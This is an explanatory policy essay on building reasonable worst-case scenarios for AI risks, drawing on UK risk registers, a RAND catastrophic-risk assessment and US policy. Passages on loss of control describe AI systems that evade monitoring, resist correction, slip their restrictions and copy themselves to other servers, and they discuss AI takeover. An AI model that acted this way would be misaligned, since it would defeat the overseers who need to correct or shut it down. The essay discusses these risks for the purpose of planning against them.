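# Constructing reasonable worst-case scenarios for artificial intelligence risks

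## What a reasonable worst-case scenario is

A reasonable worst-case scenario is the worst plausible version of a risk, after planners have set aside the highly unlikely extremes. Governments write such scenarios for floods, pandemics, power failures and terrorist attacks, then score how likely each one is and how much harm it would do. The United Kingdom has built its national emergency planning around these scenarios, and its methods are the most useful starting point for writing one for artificial intelligence (AI).

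Planners use the scenario to decide how much to prepare, such as how many hospital beds, generators and trained staff they need. Preparing only for the most likely version of an emergency would leave them overwhelmed by a bad one, while preparing for the most extreme version imaginable would mean spending without limit on events that will almost certainly never happen. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) justifies planning between these extremes as a way to make preparations proportionate and effective. According to the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*, government departments and local resilience forums (partnerships through which emergency services and other responders plan for their area) turn the scenarios into response plans and capabilities.

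A reasonable worst-case scenario marks the point where specific planning stops, and officials accept that the harm could be worse. It is neither a prediction nor an upper limit on what could happen. An older UK pandemic plan, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) published as evidence, warns that pandemics "significantly more serious than the reasonable worst case" are possible.

### From the risk owner to the public register

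The department or agency responsible for assessing a risk, called the risk owner, writes the scenario. According to an internal method paper released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), the scenario must be "challenging yet plausible" and based on intelligence reports, datasets, historical precedent or similar evidence. Cabinet Office officials encourage the owner to consult its chief scientific adviser, other departments, the intelligence agencies, industry and outside academics. Once everyone has agreed the scenario, the owner fills in a spreadsheet of likelihood and impact data, which the Cabinet Office converts into scores. Every owner writes the same kind of scenario so that nobody compares the best case of one risk with the worst case of another.

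The results go into the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), the government's internal, classified assessment of the most serious risks to the country. To be included under the same method paper, which predates a major revision in 2022, a risk had to meet the legal definition of a civil emergency or otherwise pose a serious threat to national security. There had to be evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of the event in the coming year or, for an attack, credible evidence that someone had the intent and capability to carry it out and that the UK was vulnerable. The harm had to be considerable, and the scenario had to cover something that other entries did not. Officials put risks that fell short "under review". One listed reason was that there was too little evidence to assess the risk.

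Outside experts then challenge the draft. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2023* describes review groups of professionals from industry, charities, academia and government, some organised by theme, such as cyber, and others by type of impact. These groups fill gaps in the evidence, point out uncertainty and resolve inconsistent scores. The government says it brings in so many outsiders to avoid groupthink.

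The National Risk Register (NRR) is the public version of the classified NSRA. Since 2023 the UK government has based it directly on the NSRA, leaving out only what it considers too sensitive. For some of the most sensitive risks, it groups similar scenarios and plots their average position, so readers cannot always work out the score of a single scenario. The *National Risk Register 2026*, published on 14 July 2026, has 87 stand-alone risks and 8 linked scenarios.

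### Likelihood

Likelihood in the NRR means the percentage chance that the scenario, at that level of severity, occurs at least once within a fixed period. The 2026 edition has five bands:

- score 1: under 0.2%
- score 2: 0.2–1%
- score 3: 1–5%
- score 4: 5–25%
- score 5: over 25%

Each band starts at roughly five times the probability of the one below. The top band starts at only 25% because all the risks in the assessment are fairly unlikely events. The verbal labels need some care, because the 5–25% band is "High" in the UK government's 2026 guide but "highly unlikely" on the yardstick that British intelligence analysts use.

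Assessors look two years ahead for malicious risks, such as terrorism or cyber attacks, and five years ahead for all others. Malicious threats can change much more quickly, whereas officials think they can assess accidents and natural hazards with confidence over a longer period. The difference matters for AI risks, which can be malicious or non-malicious, because the same yearly chance can fall in a higher likelihood band over five years than over two.

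Assessors also calculate the two kinds of number differently. For a flood or an industrial accident, the risk owner uses data, modelling and expert analysis. For an attack, it assesses the possible attackers' intent, their capability and the vulnerability of their targets, and combines the three into one percentage. Each score then gets a confidence rating, which the government shows on that risk's chart as lines extending from the plotted point, with longer lines for weaker evidence.

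### Impact

Assessors score harm along seven dimensions:

- human welfare, which covers deaths, injury, illness and the need for evacuation or shelter
- behavioural impacts, such as public outrage or changes in how people act
- essential services, from transport and health care to energy, food and telecommunications
- the economy
- the environment
- security, including the armed forces, police, borders and criminal justice
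- international impacts, such as damage to the UK's relations with other countries

They give each dimension a score from 0 to 5 according to the scope, scale and duration of the harm, and combine these scores into one impact score from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic). The impact score mainly reflects harm inside the UK, even when the event happens abroad.

The Cabinet Office has published thresholds for only some of the measures behind these scores. The figures below come from the 2023 edition of the UK government's *National Risk Register*, and the 2025 edition repeats them unchanged. The small overlaps between casualty ranges are in the original.

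| Impact score | Deaths | Casualties | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Minor | 1–8 | 1–18 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 Limited | 9–40 | 17–80 | Tens of millions |
| 3 Moderate | 41–200 | 81–400 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 Significant | 201–1,000 | 400–2,000 | Billions |
| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1,000 | Over 2,000 | Tens of billions |

The scale appears to remain in use in 2026. A moderate score in the new edition still means up to 200 deaths, up to 400 casualties and a cost in the hundreds of millions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*. The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) uses nearly the same method in its *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026), but gives its top score only for more than 5,000 deaths, so a "5" in one assessment is not equivalent to a "5" in another.

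### An ordinary entry: the pandemic

In the pandemic entry of the 2026 register, for example, the government plans for an unknown pathogen, often called "disease X", that causes symptoms in up to 50% of the population. It puts the likelihood at 5–25% over five years, a score of 4, and scores the impact at 5, or catastrophic.

The 2023 edition has a fuller version of the Cabinet Office's *Pandemic* entry, which explains the reasoning behind a scenario of the same size. Half the UK population is about 33.5 million people. The Cabinet Office assumes that 4% of them need hospital care (1.34 million patients) and 2.5% die (roughly 840,000 deaths). It also assumes that people do not change their behaviour and that no government measure slows the spread. Leaving out these effects probably makes the scenario harsher than a real pandemic would be, but the estimate then covers what the response has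 to deal with before the response has any effect. In the scenario, the emergency stage lasts at least nine months, and recovery takes years.

A threat of this size would cause more than 800 times the number of deaths that counts as catastrophic. UKHSA adapted the 2025 version of the scenario to influenza and estimated a cost of £1.9 trillion, with 95 million working days lost.

History also gives assessors a reasonable starting point for the likelihood score. UKHSA counts four influenza pandemics in the past hundred years. At that rate, the chance of at least one in any five-year period is about 18%, which falls within the government's band. This is a rough check, not the official calculation, and it counts every influenza pandemic, however mild, while the scenario describes a very severe one.

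The rest of the entry is for planners. The Cabinet Office lists variations, including a new coronavirus and a sexually transmitted infection, and the capabilities a response would need: early detection, contact tracing that can grow quickly, stockpiles of protective equipment, and plans for managing excess deaths. The UK government has since used the same figures for illness, hospital patients and deaths in its pandemic preparedness strategy.

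The entry has also changed with experience. Before 2023, the government based it on an influenza-like illness, assuming that a plan for influenza would mostly work for other respiratory diseases. After COVID-19, the government rewrote the scenario in more general terms.

### Acute and chronic risk

A pandemic is an acute risk, meaning a discrete event that needs an emergency response. A chronic risk is a long-term challenge that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life. Climate change and antibiotic resistance are the usual examples, and the UK government also lists AI as one. The National Risk Register (NRR) has left chronic risks out since its 2020 edition. The government assesses them separately because it considers probabilistic scoring less suitable for systemic and enduring risks.

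A scenario writer first has to distinguish acute risks from chronic ones, because a reasonable worst case normally needs an event with a beginning and a measurable extent. Under the older NSRA method, however, the owner of a chronic risk could write the scenario as an increase in the problem over a set period. A chronic risk can also make acute risks worse without having a scenario of its own. For instance, if antibiotics had stopped working, a pandemic would kill more people through secondary infections.

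### Misuse and loss of control

Two further terms, misuse and loss of control, describe how AI might cause a disaster. Misuse means that people deliberately use AI to do harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Yoshua Bengio and many other researchers, calls this "malicious use" and divides it into four categories: criminal activity and AI-generated content; influence and manipulation; cyberattacks; and biological and chemical risks. It classes loss of control as a malfunction, along with ordinary unreliability.

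Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems operate outside human oversight and people cannot readily regain control. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a passive form, in which people hand important decisions to AI systems that are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight. Competitive pressure and trust in the systems can be enough to cause this, without the systems deceiving or defying anyone. The process could take years, so it looks much like a chronic risk. In the active form, the systems undermine human control, for example by evading monitoring or resisting correction. This form is easier to write as an acute event.

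Active loss of control can be unintentional, or it can happen because someone designed or instructed a system to behave that way. The deliberate version overlaps with misuse, so a scenario writer has to decide which entry it belongs in. Most research concerns the unintentional version. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) narrows the focus further to systems that seek power, because a system that actively resists correction is harder to recover from than one that is merely unpredictable.

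Definitions of loss of control also vary in breadth, which directly affects the likelihood score. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), covers humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) points out that a product already on sale could plausibly meet that definition by failing to follow instructions reliably, even if its operators could easily fix the problem.

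The first International AI Safety Report used a much stricter definition, "no clear path to regaining control", but left it unclear whether a very difficult and expensive recovery counted. Bengio and colleagues resolved this in 2026 by requiring that regaining control be either extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts their definition. Only a catastrophe meets it, whereas a scenario that meets the Code's definition may be close to routine.

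### What makes AI difficult

AI lacks the kind of record of past events that supports the pandemic entry. The 2026 safety report found no systematic data on how common or severe misuse is, even though it is already happening, as Computer Weekly reported. The report also found too little evidence to determine when or how loss of control might occur. For misuse scenarios, assessors can partly make up for the missing data by judging intent, capability and vulnerability, as they do for terrorism. An unintentional loss of control has no human attacker to assess, and in 2025 experts disagreed about how likely active loss of control was, even within the next several years.

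A threat can be left out of an assessment altogether because there is no record of it. UKHSA did not write a separate scenario for "disease X" because it did not consider its method appropriate for an entirely hypothetical threat. This omission was acceptable because UKHSA expected any unknown disease to resemble one of the known diseases it had already covered. It is much less clear which existing entry an AI system outside human control would resemble.

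There is also no agreed upper limit to the harm from losing control of AI. Pandemic planners may disagree about whether 30% or 50% of people would fall ill, or whether 1% or 2.5% of those would die, but past diseases give them a range to work within. Loss of control has no such range. People might regain control after a costly recovery, or never regain it. Even if they never did, according to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, the outcome could be anything from a permanently worse society to the complete marginalisation of humanity, with extinction possible but not certain. The NRR's top impact score has no upper bound, so it does not distinguish between these outcomes. Excluding the "highly unlikely extremes" requires some agreement on which outcomes are extreme and how unlikely they are, and the AI experts whom a risk owner would consult do not agree on this.

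## How the UK has classified AI risks

An assessor must first decide what kind of entry AI should have, because that determines whether anyone must write a scenario. UK practice allows three kinds. A chronic risk entry describes a long-term trend and how it might develop. An amplifier makes other risks more likely or more damaging, and assessors record its effect in the scenarios for those risks. A stand-alone entry has its own scenario and scores. The UK government has discussed AI as a chronic risk since 2023, and its 2026 guidance also requires officials to treat it as an amplifier.

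### What each kind of entry produces

| Kind of entry | Scenario | Scores | Planning assumptions | Owner | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronic risk | None | None | None, but examples of vulnerabilities and mitigations | None named in the UK's published AI entry | The emergency that the trend could lead to |
| Amplifier | The scenario of the risk it worsens | Changes to that risk's scores | Changes to that risk's assumptions | The owner of that risk | Harms outside existing scenarios, and AI's total effect |
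| Stand-alone entry | Its own | Its own likelihood and impact | Its own, with the capabilities a response needs | A lead department | Slow change with no clear beginning |

Responsibility for a risk is clearest when it has a stand-alone entry. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) describes a system in which the department that deals with a subject day to day leads on its risks. That department must identify the serious ones and ensure that arrangements for planning, response and recovery are in place. Local planners get a scenario of a stated size to check their own plans against.

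Treating AI as an amplifier means updating entries that already exist. If AI makes it easier to attack hospital computers, the owner of the hospital scenario updates it, and planners work from the new figures. But this spreads AI's effect across many entries with different owners. If AI made twenty scenarios slightly more likely, no single entry would show the combined effect. This approach also misses any harm that no existing scenario contains.

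A chronic risk entry describes the problem for policy makers and gives some idea of where it may lead, but it contains no figure that a hospital or fire service could plan for.

The government's published methods suggest four questions for choosing between them:

- **Would the harm call for an emergency response?** In the UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2023), chronic risks are those that the government handles mainly through changes in strategy, policy or operations. They usually develop slowly, but not always, so speed does not settle the question.
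- **Does an existing scenario already contain the harm?** If so, AI is an amplifier of that scenario and does not need a new entry.
- **Would the harm or the planning be very different?** The government adds a further scenario to an existing risk if the impacts would differ substantially or the planning would differ significantly. Coastal, river and surface water flooding are three scenarios of one risk for this reason.
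- **Is there enough evidence to assess it?** If not, officials may only keep the risk under review.

The same subject can have more than one kind of entry. Climate change is a chronic risk that also amplifies floods and heatwaves, which have their own entries. AI could likewise be a chronic risk through its effect on jobs, an amplifier of cyber attacks, and the cause of a separate emergency.

### AI in the 2023 register

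None of the 89 risks with their own summaries in the 2023 register is an AI risk. AI appears in a short discussion of chronic risks, alongside climate change, antimicrobial resistance and organised crime. The main entries no longer covered chronic risks, and the government promised a separate process for assessing them.

Officials knew that AI did not fit neatly into the chronic group, and wrote that advances in AI had implications "spanning chronic and acute risks". Their two examples were an increase in harmful misinformation and disinformation, and a loss of economic competitiveness if the country handled AI badly, but neither was an emergency. They also repeated a promise from that year's white paper on AI to set up a central function to identify and monitor AI risks.

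The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, objected that AI was missing from the acute risks. Its *Response to the National Risk Register 2023* (2023) gives accidents, cyber attacks, and misinformation and disinformation as examples of acute effects, all of which AI could make worse. CLTR was describing AI as an amplifier of other risks, so the government could have met the objection by revising existing scenarios, without writing a new one for AI.

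In its response, CLTR also wanted the register to name a department or team as the owner of each risk, especially the cross-cutting ones, and to assign that owner actions with deadlines. It wanted the new assessment of chronic risks to include extreme outcomes and use a horizon of 15 to 25 years. Both requests matter for AI because it affects almost every department and its worst outcomes may occur after the register's five-year limit.

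### The Chronic Risks Analysis

The UK Government published the promised assessment, the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, in July 2025. It covers 26 risks, and the Cabinet Office produced it with the Government Office for Science, which brings scientific advice into government. For each risk, officials first gathered published evidence and tested it with other departments and academics. They then described possible futures, using existing government scenarios or holding workshops where there were none. Finally, they mapped which chronic and acute risks were most likely to affect one another.

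The four-page AI entry concentrates on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. It covers biased decisions, privacy, copyright, fraud, child sexual abuse material, disinformation and the deliberate corruption of training data. It also notes that the government may collect less income tax if businesses automate office work and fewer people have jobs. The entry gives no figure for the amount of harm. Its only statistic is that the computing power used to train AI models was doubling every three to four months.

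Officials separate short-term trajectories from longer-term uncertainties. In the short term, they expect that AI-enabled disinformation could increase mistrust, and that easier access to AI, particularly open-source models, could help less skilled attackers. The longer-term uncertainties are how many jobs AI will displace or create, and whether an arms race between countries will make it harder to agree on how to manage misuse. Their examples of mitigation include the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and a laboratory for AI security research announced in 2024.

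The entry, which is the government's main public assessment of AI as a chronic risk, connects AI to seven other risks. Five are chronic, such as fraud and the dominance of large technology companies. The other two are acute and involve a human attacker. These are cyber attacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, where officials note that frontier AI might help someone design a biological weapon. The entry does not include loss of control, the most extreme risk, although CLTR had asked for extreme risks. The closest statement is a general warning that AI's progress could outpace safety measures.

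The method partly explains the omission. The government advises organisations to combine several chronic risks, write short scenarios about them, and follow the consequences from one year ahead to twenty years and beyond. In its worked example, ransomware designed with AI becomes more common while firms cannot recruit enough people to defend themselves. The government also tells workshop leaders to encourage challenging ideas but redirect discussions that become overly utopian or dystopian. Redirecting them makes sense for exploring a range of futures, but not for finding the worst plausible one.

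The AI entry also became outdated quickly. Its examples of what AI can do are generating content, passing exams and making images from text. It does not discuss AI agents, which carry out complex tasks with little supervision. In October 2026, 15 months after the entry was published, the Cabinet Office announced work on how to respond to incidents caused by these agents. The government plans to publish a new analysis before the end of the current Parliament, which could last until 2029.

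### The 2026 register

The rules for acute risks seem to have become stricter with the 2026 register, with a recommendation becoming an obligation. In its guide, the UK government states that each time it updates the NSRA or the NRR, risk owners "must also evidence" how chronic risks, including AI, appear in acute events, interact with them and make them worse. When the 2025 register was current, ministers had written only that policy makers were "encouraged to consider" the implications of chronic risks, in a parliamentary answer reprinted in Parallel Parliament's *Climate Change*. The comparison is inexact because the two statements address slightly different groups.

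AI therefore remains a chronic risk and is now also formally classified as an amplifier of every risk it affects. The requirement largely addresses CLTR's objection about accidents and cyber attacks. The guide's example is a cyber attack, which AI can automate, speed up and make possible for less skilled people.

The 2026 edition appears to have no stand-alone entry for AI. The 2025 edition mentioned AI only as a chronic risk, and the Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026) counts seven additions since then. The new entries that the government has named cover:

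- interference in democracy
- cyber attacks on data infrastructure, water infrastructure and police systems
- accidental disruption to data infrastructure
- "digital resilience failure", a widespread IT outage
- disruption to the criminal justice system
- accidental damage to the gas transmission network

AI may contribute to several of these, but none is about an AI system acting outside human control. The classified NSRA could still include such a scenario.

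### The science department's own register

In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios. In his written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2026) did not say whether it would. He replied that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology keeps its own AI risk register, which covers risks to national security, defence, the economy and society, and includes loss-of-control scenarios.

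Little else about the register is public. Jarvis did not say how many loss-of-control scenarios it contains, whether they are reasonable worst cases, whether anyone has scored them, or who receives them. Local resilience forums use the classified NSRA directly, but there is no public sign that they see the science department's register. If they do not, hospitals, councils and the police may have nothing to plan from, even if the department has thought carefully about loss of control.

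The register is connected with the Central AI Risk Function, which the 2023 white paper promised. In February 2024 the government said it had built a team for this purpose in the science department and would seek views on a register of AI risks across the economy. The government has not published that register or a full account of the team's work.

It is also unclear who in the department answers for these risks. In December 2025, another question asked the department to identify its chief risk officer for national security. The minister Kanishka Narayan (2025), in *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, did not name anyone. He explained that officials report risks to the department's senior leadership team, chaired by its most senior civil servant, and that an audit and risk committee then examines them. A department can manage its own affairs well this way, but it is less accountable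 than it would be with a published entry that names a lead.

In his annual threat speech in October 2025, Ken McCallum, the head of the domestic security service MI5, also raised future risks from autonomous AI systems that might evade human oversight and control. He stressed that he was not predicting a Hollywood plot, but thought it would be reckless to ignore the potential for harm. Security assessments normally begin with an adversary's intent, but his warning covers systems that never intend harm. This kind of threat therefore does not fit neatly into either MI5's usual work or the science department's.

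### The case for the present arrangement

The best argument for leaving AI without its own scenario is that planners can prepare for consequences without knowing the cause. The government includes a representative range of risks in the NSRA rather than every possible one, then builds general capabilities, such as stockpiles and expert response teams, for the consequences that many risks share. A hospital that loses power needs generators, fuel and a plan for moving patients, whether the cause was a storm, a software fault or an AI system.

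Emergency planners also need discrete events, because they have to know how many people might need shelter, how soon and for how long. They can't work this out from a general warning that AI may transform society. Local forums also have no influence over how a company trains its models, so an AI entry could take up their time without improving their plans.

A separate entry for AI could also duplicate existing ones. If criminals use AI to break into a water company's systems, the scenario for a cyber attack on a water company already covers it. The owner of that scenario understands pumps, treatment works and the people who depend on them. A second scenario for AI would divide the responsibility and count some of the same harm twice.

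### The case against it

Critics can reply that without a scenario, nobody is required to plan for the risk, state how large the emergency could be or find out whether the country could cope. Writing a scenario can also expose what officials do not know. The Royal Academy of Engineering recommended building scenarios to explore uncertainty in its review of the NSRA, which is a reason to try it where the evidence is thin.

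The old pandemic plan, which was based on influenza, shows how planning for shared consequences can fail. Influenza and coronavirus pandemics have many of the same consequences, including full hospitals and absent staff, but the measures that slow the spread depend on the disease. Since COVID-19, the government has broadened its approach to cover all five routes by which diseases spread.

The government's register separates some risks by cause, even when they share a consequence. The 2023 edition has separate entries for a failure of the national electricity network, a physical attack on electricity infrastructure and a cyber attack on it. The 2026 edition does the same for water. The government raised the impact of a general water failure to catastrophic and added a cyber attack on water infrastructure as a new risk, which it rated moderate according to Infosecurity Magazine. Both risks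 involve loss of water. If a human attacker justifies a separate entry, an AI system that nobody can stop might justify one too.

Several recent changes to the register followed real events, which helps explain why cyber attacks have reached it before loss of control. The government added the water scenario after reported attacks on the sector, based the digital outage on the global IT failure of July 2024, and revised the power entry after the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal. If this pattern continues, the government may not add a loss-of-control scenario until a serious incident occurs. But "disease X" shows that officials can plan for a cause they have never seen, at least when they know what its effects would look like.

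### A slow loss of human influence

The first International AI Safety Report described a passive form of loss of control. This could happen if, for example, government departments, banks and hospitals handed more and more of their decisions to AI systems over ten years. Each step would save money and seem safe. By the end, few people would understand how the systems reach their decisions, the staff who could take over would have left, and no organisation could go back alone.

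This risk would have no identifiable date, so there would be no event to score and a stand-alone entry would not suit it. The remedies are also policy measures, such as keeping trained staff, requiring a manual fallback and limiting which decisions an organisation may hand over. On the government's criteria, this is a chronic risk, and the present arrangement is justified.

The weakness of the chronic entry on AI is that officials considered effects on jobs, fairness and trust, but not the possibility that people would gradually lose the ability to direct their own institutions. The closest idea in the analysis appears in the discussion of the dominance of large technology companies, where officials imagine firms threatening to leave the country unless governments lower taxes and loosen rules. That passage describes power passing from governments to companies, but the AI entry has no equivalent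 passage about power passing to AI systems.

An assessor could try to build a scenario by turning the trend into an event. UKHSA has written a reasonable worst-case scenario for declining childhood immunisation coverage, which is also a gradual change. But health officials already measure coverage as a percentage, and they know outbreaks follow when it falls far enough. Human influence over decisions has no agreed measure. An assessor could count the share of decisions that AI systems make without review, but that figure would miss cases where a person approves every decision without understanding any of them.

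Treating this loss of influence as an amplifier is more practical. The owner of the digital outage scenario could ask what would happen if AI services failed and nobody remembered how to do the work by hand. A hospital could test that in an exercise and estimate how many appointments it would lose. This would cover the part of the problem that emergency planners can act on, but not the case in which services run smoothly while people lose control over them. To address that case, the government would need a named policy owner and a way to track the trend, and a stand-alone entry in an emergency register would add little.

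### A sudden agent incident

An incident involving an AI agent can have a clear start. For example, an agent managing a large company's computer systems might get around its restrictions, copy itself to other organisations' servers and keep working towards its goal, with services beginning to fail within hours. Such an incident would be an acute risk under the government's definition.

Existing scenarios cover many of the consequences of an agent incident. Infosecurity Magazine reported that in the new digital outage entry, communications, emergency services, transport, border control and financial systems shut down. In the attack on data infrastructure, the systems take days to weeks to recover, and restoring the information could take years. A hospital that had prepared for both scenarios would be better placed in an agent incident than one that had prepared for neither.

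These plans would be less useful for ending the incident. After a faulty software update, engineers can install a correction, and the fault does not react. In a cyber attack, the police can look for the attackers. Responders to an agent incident might face software that continues to act while they work, with no person directing it. They would need to know who has the authority to order a developer or a data centre to shut it down, and how to confirm that no copies are still running. They might also have to stop using AI tools that their own plans rely on. The government seems to recognise the difference. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) warns that such an incident could develop faster and spread wider than the emergencies governments normally handle, and that responding will require new expertise.

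That meets the condition for a separate scenario, because the planning would be significantly different even if the harm were not. The scenario could still belong to an existing risk or stand alone. Under digital resilience failure, it could reuse the existing estimates of disruption and add only what is different about the response. But the main harm would then have to be a digital outage, which would exclude an agent that stole money, helped to release a pathogen, or caused little disruption but that nobody could remove. To cover those cases, an assessor would need a stand-alone entry that treats the failure to regain control as the emergency.

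## How other governments assess AI risks

The United States and Canada have assessed AI risks using methods quite different from the UK's. The US Congress ordered a study of possible catastrophes over the next 30 years, and a Canadian government office asked about 500 people to rate future disruptions. Neither exercise produced a reasonable worst-case scenario for AI, but a scenario writer could use parts of both.

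### The law behind the US assessment

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which Congress passed in December 2022, requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to report to Congress on risks that could severely damage or end human civilisation. The first report was due within a year, and another is due every ten years after that.

The report must estimate likelihood and consequences separately over the next 30 years, both for all such risks together and, where "reasonably feasible and credible", for each of the most worrying threats. Likelihoods are higher over 30 years than over the UK's usual five. A constant chance of 0.1% a year comes to about 0.5% over five years and about 3% over 30.

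Congress also asked for a list of possible threats that includes very unlikely ones and for an explanation of what prevents officials from assessing the risk better. A UK assessor could adopt both requirements. If they exclude an extreme AI outcome from a reasonable worst case, they could record the outcome, why it fell outside the cutoff and what evidence would justify including it.

A further part of the Act concerns the response. Federal agencies must add a strategy for protecting civilians to their joint emergency plans, and Congress wrote its main assumptions into the law:

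- Catastrophic incidents have destroyed several levels of critical infrastructure or taken them offline, possibly including transport, communications, energy, health care and water.
- State and local governments are equally affected, or largely unable to operate.
- The armed forces are fighting elsewhere or cannot give much help for some other reason.

None of these assumptions depends on the cause, so they would suit a severe AI incident as well as a nuclear war. They are of limited use to a hospital or council because they do not specify how many people would be affected or how long the disruption would last. They are useful for checking whether a scenario writer has assumed, without noticing, that the telephones will work and the army will be available.

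The law requires an exercise to test the strategy within a year of the strategy's completion but sets no deadline for completing it, so any delay in writing the strategy would also delay the exercise.

### AI as an amplifier

The Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency commissioned *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) from RAND, an American research organisation. The report reviews unclassified research on six hazards: AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. Its findings do not necessarily reflect the department's official position.

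They treat AI mainly as an amplifier. An asteroid or a virus causes physical harm directly, they argue, whereas AI makes other dangers worse, "like pouring gas on a fire". It can do so when malicious people use it to cause a catastrophe, or when it influences important systems in ways that conflict with human goals. They identify five sources of trouble:

- AI may give malicious people information they could not otherwise get.
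- Developers may give a system a goal that does not fully capture what they want.
- A system may malfunction when it meets unfamiliar conditions.
- Attackers may manipulate a system's training data or inputs.
- People may struggle to detect and correct its errors.

The authors then describe how these failures could contribute to the other hazards. In their nuclear example, a system that supports military decisions wrongly reports an incoming strike, and a leader orders retaliation. The false report could come from a badly specified goal or from an attacker who has tampered with the system. They think this scenario is much more likely than an AI system launching a weapon on its own. In their pandemic example, AI helps someone design a pathogen, but the person still needs the equipment and skill to make it.

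With this method, the owner of an existing risk can ask which step in the scenario AI changes and which obstacles would remain. The adjustment can also lower a risk. Willis and colleagues expect that AI could speed up vaccine development and improve asteroid monitoring, so an owner who counted only the harmful effects would overstate the change in risk.

### Uncertainty and evidence

The assessment does not use a single scale for likelihood. Its figures for natural hazards come from physical records. An asteroid large enough to devastate a city strikes about once a century, and the largest volcanic eruptions happen about once in 15,000 years. Published estimates of the probability of nuclear war this century range from negligible to more than 80%. The assessment describes the likelihood of an AI catastrophe as "deeply uncertain".

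Deep uncertainty, in the technical sense used here, means that analysts do not know, or decision-makers cannot agree on, how the main causes fit together, what probabilities to give them or how to value the possible outcomes. AI meets all these conditions. The paper found little empirical evidence about either the likelihood or the consequences of AI catastrophes, and little rigorous modelling to make up for it. It mentions surveys in which AI researchers gave probabilities, but only to show what people in the field believe.

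They did not make probabilities central to the study because evidence was sparse for several of the hazards, and they doubted that structured questioning of experts would help much with very new risks. They also thought the hazards were so different in kind that ranking them by probability would be more misleading than informative.

Their alternative was to describe each risk as a chain of events and judge how well scientists understand each link. In the false nuclear warning, scientists understand the direct effects of the weapons well, but not the chance that a leader would act on a mistaken report. A UK assessor must still enter a likelihood score, but could use the chain to decide where to look for evidence and to justify a low confidence rating.

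Willis and colleagues also consider several kinds of consequences without combining them into a single score: deaths, damage to ecosystems, instability in society and government, and reduced human capability, which includes people's control over their own surroundings. They include the last two because a disaster could be catastrophic even if it killed relatively few people. This is useful for assessing AI risks, since a lasting loss of human control might cause few deaths at first.

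### The case of AI takeover

The AI chapter is weakest on the risk of AI systems taking power from people. Willis and colleagues consider the likelihood of this over a century unknowable, and find "no compelling evidence" that it could happen in the next 30 years. They add that it is unclear how losing control of a highly capable system would lead to a catastrophe.

This does not mean the likelihood is tiny. Elsewhere, the authors warn that low confidence is different from low probability. The two references for the 30-year judgement concern AI consciousness and whether language models really gain new abilities suddenly. Neither settles the matter, because a system could resist being shut down without being conscious, and its abilities could have grown gradually. The chapter also warns that a system behaving in a hostile way might be difficult to shut down.

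The judgement is also dated. In 2024, Willis and colleagues described existing AI systems as narrow, each confined to one kind of mental task. That description does not fit the general-purpose agents of 2026. Under the Act's ten-year timetable, the next report is not due until 2033.

The chapter also offers emergency planners little guidance on what to do after an AI catastrophe has begun. Its table of ways to manage each hazard marks response and recovery "not applicable" for AI because the pathways and outcomes are too uncertain. But if AI mainly amplifies pandemics and wars, the measures listed for those hazards still apply, including food stockpiles and faster development of medicines. The "not applicable" entry also conflicts with the chapter's general advice for deeply uncertain risks, which is to adopt measures that help against many hazards and test them against a wide range of plausible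 scenarios.

An assessor could resolve this by separating AI's effects on existing risks from "unaligned artificial general intelligence", as Willis and colleagues do in one of their charts. The term refers to a hypothetical system that is as capable as people across most mental tasks but has goals that conflict with theirs. Of the measures Willis and colleagues list, the most relevant to such a system is the ability to modify or withdraw it, which they present as a way to interrupt the process before it causes a catastrophe.

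### What followed in the United States

Federal policy has since moved towards a national register. The White House's *Executive Order 14239* (March 2025) shifted responsibility for preparedness towards states, local governments and individuals, and called for a National Risk Register within 240 days, a deadline that fell in November 2025. The White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (June 2026) still described implementing the register as a future step.

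The strategy presents AI only as an asset, such as a technology that can help modernise infrastructure. It does not list AI as a hazard or mention the 2022 Act. It also says officials should quantify risk from realistic assessments and avoid "extreme, speculative, or fantastical scenarios".

A reasonable worst case has a similar aim, but the UK method has included a numerical test for excluding scenarios, and the American strategy has no such test. One official could therefore dismiss a loss-of-control scenario because it has never happened, and another could accept it because specialists take it seriously, without either breaking a rule.

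The strategy also states that the "all-hazards" approach, in which one set of general capabilities serves many kinds of emergency, has reached its limit. It calls for targeted investments with measurable returns. This could leave a gap for AI, because countries rely mostly on general capabilities to prepare for hazards with uncertain pathways. If the new register has no AI entry, there will be nothing to justify a targeted investment either.

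Outside government, Lohn (2026) also found little empirical evidence for estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe. Lohn's brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, recommends ways to express uncertainty other than probabilities. In RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) consulted 24 American experts to find the most promising laws and policies for preventing AI catastrophes. They used a Delphi study, in which participants usually answer in several rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's. The harms they considered included loss of human control, cyberattacks and biological weapons.

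### Canada's survey of disruptions

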